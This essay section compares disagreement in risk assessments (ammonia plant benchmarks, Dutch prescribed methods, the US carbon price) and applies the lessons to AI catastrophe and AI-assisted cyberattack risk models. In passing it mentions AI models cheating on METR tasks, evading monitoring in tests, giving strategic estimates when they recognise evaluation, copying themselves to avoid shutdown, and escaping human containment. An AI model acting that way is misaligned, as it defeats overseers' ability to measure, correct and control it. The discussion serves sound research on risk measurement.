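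Common inputs could not remove the guesswork from the estimate for the truck's unloading arm. Team 3 considered four causes of failure: the arm breaks, the truck moves while still attached, a flange (the rim where two pipes join) is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Failure records covered only the first cause, so the team had to guess the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total.

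At ten deliveries a year, Team 3's revised estimate works out to one such accident in about 4,800 deliveries, and the lowest estimate to one in 67 million. Lauridsen and colleagues call Team 3's figure exceptionally pessimistic and note that the other estimates fall within two orders of magnitude of each other. But a team that thinks of more ways for an accident to happen should get a higher estimate, and a truck that moves too early is a real hazard. Leaving Team 3 out would make the teams appear to agree more, but it wouldn't show that the others were right.

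The wider range for a bursting truck tank has a different cause. Team 5's estimate rose about 600-fold, while the other teams' estimates halved or stayed the same. The team's first estimate matches a yearly failure rate of 6.5 in a million multiplied by ten hours on site. The common inputs used 15 hours instead, which should have raised the result by only 50%. Lauridsen and colleagues don't explain the jump, which may be an error in the recalculation.

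### Agreement on rankings and limits

Although their estimates were far apart, the six teams ranked the accidents in a fairly similar order. Four of them rated the ship's unloading arm as the most likely to fail. Lauridsen and colleagues report full agreement that the bursting truck tank was the least likely accident, but Team 4 gave the ten-inch pipe a lower frequency. The teams agreed less about the middle of the list. The truck's unloading arm ranked second for Team 3 but seventh out of ten for Team 2.

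The seventh team used a different model structure and got nearly the opposite ranking. Instead of estimating frequencies, it counted how many independent things would have to go wrong before an accident could happen, and treated accidents that needed fewer failures as more likely. By this count, the bursting truck tank was among the most likely accidents and the ship's unloading arm among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues object that counting barriers is not enough, because one strong barrier may protect better than three weak ones. So only the teams that already shared an approach agreed on the ranking.

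All six teams also found the plant too dangerous for its surroundings under a Dutch limit on accidents that kill many people. The limit allows accidents with N or more deaths at most 0.001/N² times a year, which for ten deaths is once in 100,000 years. The teams calculated that accidents with that frequency would affect between 20 and 2,000 people, all more than ten.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the organisers invented the population around the plant and deliberately made it much denser than European countries allow, so that differences between the teams would be easier to see. A smaller population would have lowered every team's figures, and one small enough to halve the lowest estimate several times over could have put some teams below the limit and left others above it. Teams tend to reach the same verdict easily when a risk is far from the limit, so a hundredfold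 spread in their estimates matters most when the risk is close to it.

Planners also need a distance, because they have to decide where people may build. For the burst of a pressurised tank, the teams calculated how far from the plant the ammonia would stay concentrated enough to kill 1% of people exposed for half an hour. Their answers ran from 570 to 3,800 metres. Circles with those radii cover about 1 and 45 square kilometres.

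Some of the disagreement about distances again arose because teams interpreted the question differently. For a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that all the ammonia escaped at once. Others assumed that the steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one team assumed that 40% of the roof failed. Lauridsen and colleagues rate the definition of the accident as the most important source of uncertainty in the analysis. But the largest differences came from a gap in knowledge. When a ship's tank spills ammonia onto water, part of it dissolves and part evaporates, and the teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%. In unfavourable weather, their lethal distances for that accident ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

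The overall risk maps agreed better than many of the inputs. Five teams drew comparable lines around the area where a permanent resident would have more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying from an accident at the plant. The line's average distance from the plant ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, only about a factor of two. One likely reason is that a plant's total risk, unlike Carlsmith's product of premises, is a sum over many accidents, so a large error about an unlikely accident may hardly change the total.

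ASSURANCE followed a similar European exercise that ran from 1988 to 1990 with 11 teams. The earlier exercise also found very large differences, but its organisers could not trace their sources in enough detail (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000, *ASSURANCE*). A later exercise on an imaginary hydrogen filling station had the same problem. Its first phase left too many assumptions free for anyone to tell which ones caused the differences, so a second phase fixed which accidents the teams assessed (*Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*). Without such a step, assessors can publish all their estimates and still not learn why they disagree.

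Pasman and Fabiano, in *Trends, problems and outlook in risk assessments*, judge that the spread had narrowed between the two ammonia exercises but that its root causes remained. Lauridsen and colleagues also mention an older European exercise on the reliability of technical systems. Each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the range of values that different teams chose, so it was a poor guide to how far another competent team's answer might differ.

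### One calculation method by law

The Netherlands eventually dealt with the spread by removing most of the choices. Dutch analysts already had common guidelines, the coloured books. *Benchmark risk analysis models* (2002), from the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM), tested how well the guidelines worked by comparing five sets of tools on an imaginary plant. The results were largely within one order of magnitude of each other, which RIVM considered a tremendous improvement on earlier exercises.

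But every participant had departed from the guidelines somewhere, because of the software, for convenience or on principle. RIVM thought the spread could hardly shrink further unless the guidelines became law. Common rules in banking also leave lenders room to calculate different risks for the same loans.

In 2006 the Netherlands went further and prescribed a single software package, SAFETI-NL, which analysts must now use with an official manual. *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning* (van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, 2013) explains the decision as a matter of legal certainty. Lawmakers accepted that there was no single correct result, but they did not want the choice of model or an expert's judgement to decide whether a plant broke a legal limit.

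The prescribed method fixes most of the inputs. One accident that matters a great deal in Dutch planning is the explosion of a liquefied gas tank, whose contents boil as they escape and can ignite in a fireball. To model the fireball at a filling station, an analyst supplies only the pressure setting of the safety valve and the volume of the fireball. Two analysts who enter the same values must get the same answer. Where the method fully covers a plant, it has therefore cut the spread between analysts' estimates from as much as a factor of ten to almost nothing.

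This is narrowing by convention, and the prescribed values have a weak basis. Van Xanten and colleagues traced the probability of a tank explosion back to three studies from 1969, 1974 and 1975, which mostly concerned steam vessels. At the end of the 1970s, Dutch analysts cut the resulting failure rate by a factor of at least ten without thoroughly explaining why. The Dutch figure is now between 0.7 and 2.5 explosions in 10 million years. The British regulator uses 1 in 100,000 years for stationary installations, which is 40 to 140 times higher.

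This number determines how close to a filling station people may live. For a medium-sized station whose delivery trucks lack heat insulation, the yearly chance of death falls to one in a million at 50 metres from the filling point. That distance would be 100 metres if an explosion during unloading were 50% more likely, and 190 metres if it were ten times as likely.

Some of the prescribed inputs are pessimistic. van Xanten and colleagues compared three published formulas for how much heat kills a person. The Dutch formula predicted that at least half of those exposed would die at distances of up to 200 metres from a large truck explosion. That distance was 130 metres with the British formula and 70 metres with one from a standard textbook. The Dutch formula's pessimism partly offsets the low probability assigned to an explosion. A method can therefore give a reasonable total from two doubtful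 inputs, and correcting only one of them could make the total less accurate.

The official manual also keeps a known error so that new results stay in line with older ones. The method ties the chance that escaping gas ignites to the amount of gas, which van Xanten and colleagues call physically incorrect because a fire that causes the explosion will always ignite the gas. Pasman and Fabiano call the choice to prescribe one model "scientifically unsatisfactory" and fear that it discourages improvement. Hans Pasman is an author of both critiques, so they are not independent.

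A fairer complaint might be that the method changes slowly, since the Dutch authorities do revise it. RIVM's *Framework for the adjustment of the quantitative risk assessment methodology* sets out the steps for incorporating new findings into the legally prescribed method. RIVM concluded that the results of version 6.54 of the software no longer matched current knowledge, and it prepared a replacement with more than 40 improvements to the models. Another new version came into use in January 2025, according to RIVM. Until an error is corrected, however, every analyst using the method makes it, so disagreement between them can't reveal it.

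The rule also applies only within national borders. In *An international comparison of four quantitative risk assessment approaches*, experts from France, Britain, the Netherlands and the Belgian region of Wallonia assessed the same imaginary gas store by their own methods, which turned out to be very different. According to PreventionWeb's *Handbook of scenarios for assessing major chemical accident risks*, the European Commission's research centre published common accident descriptions for six types of dangerous substance, and eight teams from national and regional authorities tried them out on two imaginary sites. These descriptions address the largest source of uncertainty in ASSURANCE, but each country still chooses its own probabilities and limits.

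### The price of a tonne of carbon

American climate policy shows what can happen when successive governments disagree about a prescribed input. The social cost of carbon is the estimated harm, in dollars, that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide does over the long period it affects the climate. US agencies have used it to decide whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost.

In 2010 a working group of federal agencies under President Obama set up something close to a shared method. It ran three economic models, DICE, FUND and PAGE, with the same scenarios for growth and emissions, the same range for how strongly the climate responds, and the same discount rates. At a discount rate of 3%, PAGE put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $30, DICE at about $28 and FUND at about $6. The results still varied fivefold despite the common inputs, because the models used different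 estimates of how much damage warming would do. The group weighted the models equally to get a figure of $21.

The discount rate converts future harm into today's money. At 2% a year, $100 of damage a hundred years from now counts as $13.80 today. At 3% it counts as $5.20, and at 7% as 12 cents.

Later administrations changed both this rate and whose losses counted. The table gives their main estimates for a tonne emitted in 2020, in prices from slightly different base years.

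| Estimate | Harm counted | Discount rate | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Trump administration | United States | 7% | about 1 |
| First Trump administration | United States | 3% | about 7 |
| Biden administration, interim (2021) | World | 3% | 51 |
| Environmental Protection Agency (2023) | World | 2% | 190 |

The first Trump administration's estimates of the social cost of carbon and the interim Biden estimate used the same three models. Counting only harm within the United States lowers the figure from $51 to $7, and raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% lowers it from $7 to $1. Together, these two choices reduce the estimate by a factor of about 50 without any new finding about the climate.

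Supporters of the domestic figure say that Americans pay for American rules, so agencies should compare those costs with benefits to Americans. Opponents answer that emissions harm everyone wherever they occur, and that other countries are more likely to cut theirs if the United States counts the harm it does abroad. Economists can use market interest rates to argue about the discount rate, but part of that dispute is about how much people today owe to people in the next century, which a better climate model cannot settle.

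The rise to $190 was partly scientific, because the Environmental Protection Agency replaced the old models with newer estimates of growth, warming and damage. Rennert and colleagues, whose 2022 study in *Nature* contributed to this work, calculated $80 a tonne at a discount rate of 3% and $185 at 2%. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the increase from $51 to $185 came from better modelling and two thirds from the lower rate.

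The agency's 2023 report also contains the clearest case of agreement between models. It used three separate methods to estimate damage, which gave between $190 and $200 at a 2% discount rate. Lowering the discount rate from 2.5% to 1.5% raised the combined estimate from $120 to $340. By 2023, then, little of the spread came from the choice of damage method, and most of it came from the choice of discount rate.

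The federal government has since stopped using the method almost entirely. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump disbanded the working group, withdrew its estimates and told the Environmental Protection Agency to consider dropping the calculation from federal decisions. In May 2025 the White House office that reviews regulations told agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it. The method had stayed in use when its inputs changed in 2017 and 2021, but its use depended on each new president wanting an estimate.

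### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

Some disagreement about AI risk probably resembles the disagreement about the ten-inch pipe. An assessor outside an AI company may have to guess how many copies of a system are running, which computers they can reach, and how often a person checks their work, while someone at the company knows or could find out. If a shared method required developers to supply such facts, it could remove large differences that have nothing to do with anyone's view of AI. It would also have to describe the catastrophe precisely, since even engineers understood "catastrophic rupture" in three ways.

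With the length and use of the pipe settled, the teams still needed a failure rate per metre, and published records kept most of their rates within a factor of about two. No such records exist for AI catastrophe. An assessor estimating the chance that people fail to contain a system far more capable than themselves is closer to the position of Team 3 when it had to guess how often a truck moves too early. The containment estimate may be even harder to check, because anyone who doubted Team 3's guess could at least count deliveries and accidents at other plants.

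Records don't settle every disagreement in chemical safety either. Catastrophic tank failures are rare, so the Dutch relied on data about steam vessels from decades earlier, while the British used newer data on pressure vessels and got a figure 40 to 140 times higher. They chose different reference classes, as people do when they compare AI with a new species or with a new product. Steam vessels and gas tanks are at least both pressure vessels. The comparisons behind some parts of an AI model are much looser, so it is hard to expect better agreement there.

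Carbon pricing most resembles AI risk assessment where assessors disagree about values. Carlsmith's last premise, that permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe, is partly an ethical claim. A limit based on the expected harm from AI would raise the same issues as the carbon price if governments counted only their own citizens or discounted harm to later generations. Assessors can estimate the probability of extinction by a fixed date without settling most of these issues. The carbon case is therefore weak evidence about how far apart such estimates would remain, and better evidence about how governments behave when a prescribed number has expensive consequences.

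Dutch law could impose one method because a single state had authority over every plant and analyst. The two governments that disagree about AI are under no such authority. Either could leave the agreement if the prescribed value for containment made its AI programme illegal, and both would know this when negotiating the value. Even under one constitution, the United States could not keep its discount rate fixed across three administrations.

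Prescribing that value would also create a problem that van Xanten and colleagues found at filling stations. The Dutch method uses the same failure rates for well-run and badly run sites, so training staff better doesn't lower a site's calculated risk. If a method fixed the chance of a containment failure at 10% for every AI company, a company whose real chance was 2% would receive the same estimate as one whose real chance was 50%, and neither could improve its result by containing its systems better. To give the safer company a lower estimate, the method would have to let the value vary with evidence about each company's safeguards, and assessors would then have to agree on how much that evidence should change the value.

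## Which inputs of AI risk models can now be measured

Most evidence about an AI system comes from tests, but a test score is not a probability of harm. Touzet and colleagues call capability scores inputs to a risk model, not its output. In December 2025 a team centred on SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published models that try to estimate the probability of harm from test scores. The most detailed ones concern cybercrime, which does far less damage than a global catastrophe but for which some data exist. These models show which inputs researchers can measure today and which they still have to guess.

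### From a test score to a loss in dollars

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step procedure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack.

The first step is to choose a scenario. Combining types of attacker, target and method gives about 560 possibilities, and the team kept nine that were realistic and in which AI could plausibly help. One is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. A criminal group of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in a company's public website, copies and encrypts its data, and demands around $100,000.

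The second step is to break the scenario into parts:

Expected yearly loss = attacking groups × attempts per group × probability of success × damage per success

The probability that an attack succeeds is itself calculated from several estimates. MITRE, an American research organisation, keeps a public list of 14 tactics that attackers use, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers. In the model, an attack works only if the attackers succeed at every tactic it includes. Experts estimate the chance of success at each tactic given success at the previous one, and the product of these estimates is the chance that the attack works.

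Next, the team uses police and security-company reports and past cases to estimate every input for a world where AI gives attackers no real help. An expert then reviews the estimates. To test this review, the team once falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer, but it suggests that a specialist can spot a wrong number for a familiar step.

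The fourth step is to choose tests of AI systems. The team used Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

In the fifth step, experts turn test results into inputs. They consider a particular task and suppose it is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve. They then estimate how many attacks criminals with full access to that system would attempt, and how likely each step would be to succeed. For each estimate, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The ransomware model has ten inputs and five tasks per benchmark, so each expert makes about 50 estimates. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine answered alone, discussed their reasons in an online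 workshop, and answered again.

Finally, a computer fits a curve to each expert's answers and repeatedly draws random values from these curves to calculate the loss. Each draw takes all its inputs from one expert, so the final distribution keeps the experts' disagreement. The invented example below has two experts.

| | Without AI | Expert A, with AI | Expert B, with AI | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
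| Attacking groups | 200 | 300 | 600 | 2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 | 40 | 2.7 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% | 9% | 1.1 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | $1.2 million | 2 |
| Yearly loss | $50 million | $216 million | $2.6 billion | 12 |

About half the draws would fall near $216 million and half near $2.6 billion. The average would be about $1.4 billion, which neither expert expects.

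The nine real experts' answers produced a similar result. The average loss calculated from them was above the middle half of the distribution, so a minority of very high values raised it substantially. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage.

### How far the nine experts differed

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attacks, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task got harder, while that about probabilities stayed similar. Murray and colleagues summarise in words what the experts said about each input.

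| Input | Agreement and dispute |
|---|---|
| Number of groups | Whether the main barrier for newcomers is skill, which AI could supply, or reputation and contacts |
| Attempts per group | Whether groups would want many more attacks, given the risk of attracting attention |
| Getting into the network | General agreement that easy tasks imply almost no help, while hard ones could bring success close to 100% |
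| Running malicious code | Whether AI would help skilled groups or only weaker ones |
| Gaining higher access rights | Wide range on harder tasks; whether success depends mainly on the victim's defences |
| Moving between computers | Large spread; attackers can do this in several ways, and AI may help with only some |
| Locking the data | Some experts close to 100% on the hardest tasks |
| Getting the victim to pay | Among the most disputed probabilities; whether an AI that is good at hacking is also good at negotiating |
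| Size of the ransom | Whether AI could find better ways to put pressure on a company, or its means and policies limit what it pays |

Several of these disputes have little to do with AI capabilities. A better hacking test can't measure whether criminals want to triple their attacks or whether a company has a policy of never paying ransoms. Research on ransomware groups might help more.

The experts' stated uncertainty was also a poor guide to how far they were from the group average. If experts take each other's views seriously, those furthest from the average should give the widest ranges. The correlation between this distance and the width of an expert's range averaged only 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave an AI-assisted value that was a third of the value without AI, perhaps because they overlooked the latter. Another gave the same answer for an input at every level of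 AI ability, which may have been carelessness or a considered view that the benchmark was irrelevant.

Probabilities may have varied less because they can't exceed 100%, while the number of attacks has no such limit. If a step already succeeds 40% of the time, AI can make success at most 2.5 times as likely.

### Three groups of inputs

We can sort the inputs of an AI risk model by how far tests can settle them.

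| | In the ransomware model | In a catastrophe estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Measured by tests | Which hacking tasks an AI system solves | How long a task an AI system can complete; whether it tries to evade monitoring during a test |
| Inferred from tests by judgement | How much more often each step succeeds with AI; how many more attacks criminals attempt | Whether more capable systems will behave like the ones people tested |
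| Not measurable before the event | Attacks of a kind nobody has attempted; the damage from the very largest | Whether people could regain control after a major AI disaster |

Values for a world without AI come from incomplete records. Attackers rarely describe their failures, and companies often don't disclose that they were hacked. Murray and colleagues found widely different values for the same statistic in different sources. The records may also become harder to use as criminals adopt AI in less visible ways, because it becomes difficult to know what they would have achieved without it.

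Nearly all the AI-related inputs in the ransomware model belong to the second group. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score to a change in any of them. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* viewed benchmarks similarly. According to Jackson and colleagues, a benchmark is most useful for showing that an ability exists, not how likely people are to use it or how much harm would follow.

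For the third group, the procedure begins to fail. If amateur hackers have never attacked a uranium-processing plant, multiplying the number of past attacks by any factor for AI assistance still gives zero, so someone has to choose an absolute number instead. Loss of control over AI has the same problem because it can't happen without AI, so there is no earlier rate to scale up. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a forerunner of the December models, calls such scenarios unprecedented by definition and concludes that early estimates must rely heavily on experts.

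### When a measurement depends on the scoring rule

Even the first group is less reliable than it seems. Real AI systems don't fully fit the assumption in the experts' question, which is that a system solves every task up to some level of difficulty and usually fails above it. BountyBench has no official order of difficulty, so the team used an AI system to rank its 47 tasks, and a cybersecurity expert checked part of the ranking. OpenAI's o3 model had solved five of the tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, counting from the easiest.

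Murray and colleagues added the difficulty ranks of the five BountyBench tasks that o3 solved, which gave 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would take the sum past 113, so they treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. One of their methods for Cybench was to count the tasks a system had solved and credit it with that many of the easiest. That method would have credited o3 with only five tasks on BountyBench. Someone worried about o3's best performance might instead use the hardest task it solved, which ranked 41st.

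The model for simulated experts divides BountyBench into ten levels. The three rules put o3 on the third, second and seventh levels respectively. People who agree on which five tasks o3 solved could therefore still enter different abilities into the model by using different rules.

Scoring rules can matter even more for measures of general ability. METR reports a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. METR's June 2026 figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures gives a longer horizon.

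An employer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure, but someone estimating the danger from an uncontrolled system may consider skilful cheating a relevant ability. The highest time-horizon estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. Some of the difference may come from a shortage of long tasks. METR had warned in May 2026 that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

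A shared method could usefully prescribe the scoring rule. The choice of rule would be a convention, but a fairly harmless one, because anyone can also publish the result under another rule.

An international network of national AI institutes has begun to work on such rules. It ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, followed by a third exercise on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In the third, Singapore's institute led tests for leaks of sensitive information and for fraud, and Britain's led tests of hacking. The participants focused more on problems of method than on the scores. Common protocols should narrow differences in test scores, as a common pipe length did for estimates of the ammonia store's risk. But two institutes that agree on a system's score may still disagree about how many more attacks the system would cause.

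### What a trial with laboratory novices settled

Uplift studies can replace judgement with measurement by comparing people who have AI help with people who don't. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that tested whether language models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory biology. Of the participants with a language model, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without one.

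So few people finished that the difference, about one participant in seventy, is weak evidence of whether AI helped. The researchers also pooled the separate tasks, in an analysis they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On that estimate, AI help could have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

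The trial still narrows the plausible range. Suppose one assessor thought these models made novices ten times as likely to succeed at each task, and another thought they made no difference. If both accept the trial, the first must lower that estimate to about 2.6 at most. The evidence thus reduces the ratio between their estimates from 10 to less than 3, without anyone prescribing a value.

The remaining uncertainty grows when a model multiplies several steps. Suppose a biological attack requires three such tasks, each with a low chance of success. An uplift of 1.4 on each makes the whole chain 2.7 times as likely. Using the low end of the interval for every task makes the chain 0.4 times as likely, and using the high end makes it 18 times as likely. The high estimate is therefore 44 times the low one for three tasks, compared with 3.5 times for one. This is a worst case because it assumes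 the true value lies at the same end of the interval for every task.

Both sides can also question how far the result applies outside the study. A worried assessor can point out that AI has improved since mid-2025 and that a determined group may include trained biologists. A sceptic can answer that success in a supervised laboratory is far from a working weapon. Murray and colleagues add that uplift studies are expensive, limited to systems that already exist, and sometimes practically impossible. For example, nobody can run a realistic trial with a leading state's best hackers.

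Jackson and colleagues suggest using trials to check parts of a risk model. Experts could predict a trial's result before anyone sees it, and the modellers could then compare the predictions with the result. This would test the experts' judgement on the kind of input where a model depends on it most.

### Where a catastrophe estimate gets its width

In the ransomware model, the human experts disagreed most about quantities. Across all nine cyber models, no single factor explained most of the uncertainty in the total, and the number of groups, attempts, chance of success and damage all contributed to a similar degree. (Eight of the nine models used only simulated experts, so this says less about how human experts would differ.)

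A catastrophe estimate is different because it is mostly a product of probabilities, some of which may be tiny. The ceiling of 100% limits disagreement only when a probability is fairly high. Carlsmith put the chance that humanity permanently loses power after an AI disaster at 40%, while one of his reviewers put it at 0.5%. The ransomware experts agreed most closely on probabilities, but in an estimate of extinction, probabilities can produce nearly all the width.

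Better tests would leave much of that width in place. In the three-step example, the two governments' estimates differed by factors of 4, 10 and 25, or 1,000 overall. Suppose tests settle the first step completely and halve the gap on the second on a logarithmic scale, from a factor of 10 to about 3.2. The final estimates would still differ by a factor of about 79. That is a substantial reduction, over a third of the original gap on the logarithmic scale, but most of the remaining gap would come from the third step, containment, where assessors fall back on their priors.

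Experts can also underestimate the average harm per attack by overlooking rare, very large losses. Suppose 999 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $10 billion. The average is about $11 million, but an expert who forgets the rare attack will say $1 million. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a range around the average and acknowledge that this probably underestimates the total when rare attacks cause most of the damage. They recommend modelling extreme losses separately. Those losses are a correction to the total in a cyber-loss estimate, but they are the whole subject of a catastrophe estimate.

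Cyber models, unlike extinction models, can also be checked against yearly damage figures. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the figures don't change, its designers have good reason to revise it.

Inputs that share a cause add further uncertainty. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so the two steps tend to succeed together. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten inputs has 45. Most current models treat the inputs as independent, which is simpler but rarely justified. Estimating all the relationships would require still more judgement from the same few experts.

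### Simulated experts

Workshop participants thought useful estimates require people who know both the field at risk and how AI is developing, and such people are rare. Estimating the inputs for a single scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. The participants considered using experienced forecasters instead, but doubted that general forecasting skill would extend to such technical questions.

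Murray and colleagues therefore asked human experts about only the ransomware scenario and used five simulated experts for the other eight. Each simulated expert was the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, given a description of an imaginary cybersecurity specialist. The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the humans.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. When two inputs that are each 70% lower are multiplied, the product is about one-eleventh as large. In some cases, the humans' estimate of how much AI would increase total losses was more than ten times the simulated one.

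Simulated experts can also give higher estimates than people. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared panels of simulated experts with two human panels on the chance that criminals develop working malware with AI help. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by an average of 12.8 percentage points and were systematically higher, although both ranked the tasks in the same order. The largest disagreement was over the hacking puzzle "Unbreakable", for which the simulated experts estimated 51% to 61% and the humans 30% to 39%. The humans had noticed that the puzzle's recorded solving time made it look harder than it was. The simulated experts may have relied on that time without correcting for this.

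Whether simulated experts reduce disagreement or hide it depends on why they agree. On the ransomware model, their answers varied less than the human experts' did. Murray and colleagues say this could be genuine agreement, or the simulated experts could have been too similar. The second explanation seems more likely, because five copies of one language model have the same training, and telling one that it is a veteran hacker doesn't give it a veteran's experience. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people who learned about cybercrime in different jobs.

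If our two governments both used the same simulated panel, their estimates would nearly match, but neither would have learned anything about the other's reasons. This would be narrowing by convention, with the choice of language model as the prescribed input. They could disagree again as soon as one of them switched to another developer's model. Jackson and colleagues cite research that found inconsistent answers across language models and a bias toward situations common in the training data. A simple precaution would be to run the panel on several developers' models and publish the spread in their estimates.

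Narrow uncertainty ranges can also distort a model's estimates. The cyber models implied that current AI reduces expected losses from espionage by leading states and from ransomware against large companies. One reason was that the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those for a world without AI, which removed high values and lowered the average. Part of the apparent reduction therefore came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

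Using AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems is also circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems may recognise when people are evaluating them, and that their estimates could then become biased or even strategic. They don't want to exclude simulated experts for this reason, but they call for validation and human oversight. Malcolm Murray, Jakub Kryś and Henry Papadatos co-wrote the workshop paper and also worked on the cyber models that use simulated experts, so the paper's qualified support isn't independent. The paper records that some participants were sceptical.

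Simulated experts look most useful where people can check their output. They could flag an estimate mistakenly set below the no-AI value, or fill in inputs that hardly affect the total. They could also predict the results of uplift trials before publication. If they did this well over many trials, even a sceptic would have some reason to trust them on similar inputs. But no such record could show that they are right about whether people would regain control after an AI disaster.

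## What a located disagreement is good for

Suppose a shared method shows two governments only that they disagree mainly about whether people could contain a very capable AI. Supporters can still call this progress, because the governments know which question to research and what to negotiate about. They may also find that part of their disagreement is about values.

### Choosing what to research

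Sensitivity analysis means changing an assumption and checking how much the result changes. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers models linking the economy and the climate, describes it as the most common method when nobody can assign probabilities to the competing models or values.

In the earlier example, the two governments agreed on a limit of 0.1% over ten years. The first government's inputs were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and the second's were 0.2, 0.05 and 0.02. The table shows what each government's estimate becomes if it adopts the other's value for one step.

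| Step on which it gives way | First government | Second government |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.02% |
| Someone builds a far more capable system | 5% | 0.08% |
| The system pursues unintended aims | 2% | 0.2% |
| People fail to contain it | 0.8% | 0.5% |

If either government adopts the other's estimate for the first step, its verdict doesn't change, so better forecasts of AI progress would be a poor way to end this dispute. The second government's risk estimate rises above the limit if it adopts the first's estimate for either unintended aims or containment. The first government's falls below the limit, to 0.08%, only if it adopts the second's estimates for both. Changing one step at a time would miss this, so analysts should also test combinations.

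Neither government could have learned any of this from the two totals. But researchers who followed the analysis would mostly study containment, the question tests can do least to settle. The adversarial collaboration had a similar problem, because resolving its best crux was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

Opponents may also agree on a test because it matters little to either of them. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this danger in a project that set theories of consciousness against each other. The researchers wanted experiments on which every theory made a prediction, and that requirement can lead researchers to test peripheral claims. Whether an AI can copy itself by 2030 may likewise be peripheral for a sceptic whose doubts are about the following seventy years.

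More research can even widen the range of estimates. *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) describes estimates of how fast water seeps through Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed American store for nuclear waste. Early estimates were 4 to 10 millimetres a year. Later work lowered them to between 0.1 and 1 millimetre a year, and further studies supported that range for over a decade. The Department of Energy, which was developing the site, sponsored this research.

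Then the department, under pressure from outside reviewers, drilled a tunnel. Rock 300 metres down contained traces of radioactive isotopes from atmospheric bomb tests, so some water had reached that depth in under 50 years. Seven outside experts now gave a range of 1 to 30 millimetres. Attempts to repeat the isotope measurements produced inconsistent results.

This is a good argument against promising that research will bring estimates together, but a weaker one against locating the dispute. If the isotope results were right, the earlier agreement was mistaken, and knowing which number mattered helped people find the mistake.

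### Giving opponents more to contest

Sarewitz argues more broadly that complicated problems have an "excess of objectivity", meaning that there are so many legitimate facts that each side can assemble a scientifically respectable case. Breaking a risk into steps could give people more places to build such a case.

One of Sarewitz's examples is a 2001 paper reporting that genes from genetically modified maize had spread into native Mexican varieties. A plant geneticist judged the paper by the standards of his laboratory and called it worthless. An ecologist who studied how genes spread between plants accepted that the second half was flawed but thought the first half was well supported. Sarewitz believes they cared about different questions because they were trained in different fields. People assessing AI risk who trust different kinds of reasoning could similarly agree that containment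 is the disputed step and then bring incompatible evidence to it.

Publishing the inputs also shows people which number to defend. The second government stays under the limit as long as its value for containment is below 0.1. Officials who want to keep building AI therefore have a reason to fund research likely to support a lower value, and their opponents have a reason to attack it.

Sarewitz suggests a "quiet period" in deadlocked controversies, during which anyone who makes a scientific claim in a public forum must also declare their values and interests. His evidence comes from cases he chose, many of which went badly, and he acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is a possible exception. Scientists had traced the damage mainly to one group of chemicals, but governments were receptive to cuts before scientists had resolved the main questions, and DuPont had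 invented substitutes. So identifying the cause may help most when acting on it is fairly cheap.

### Trading on a known difference

People can sometimes make a bargain because they disagree about a probability. The adversarial collaboration's leading crux was whether evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The sceptics' median probability was 1%, and the concerned group's was 25%.

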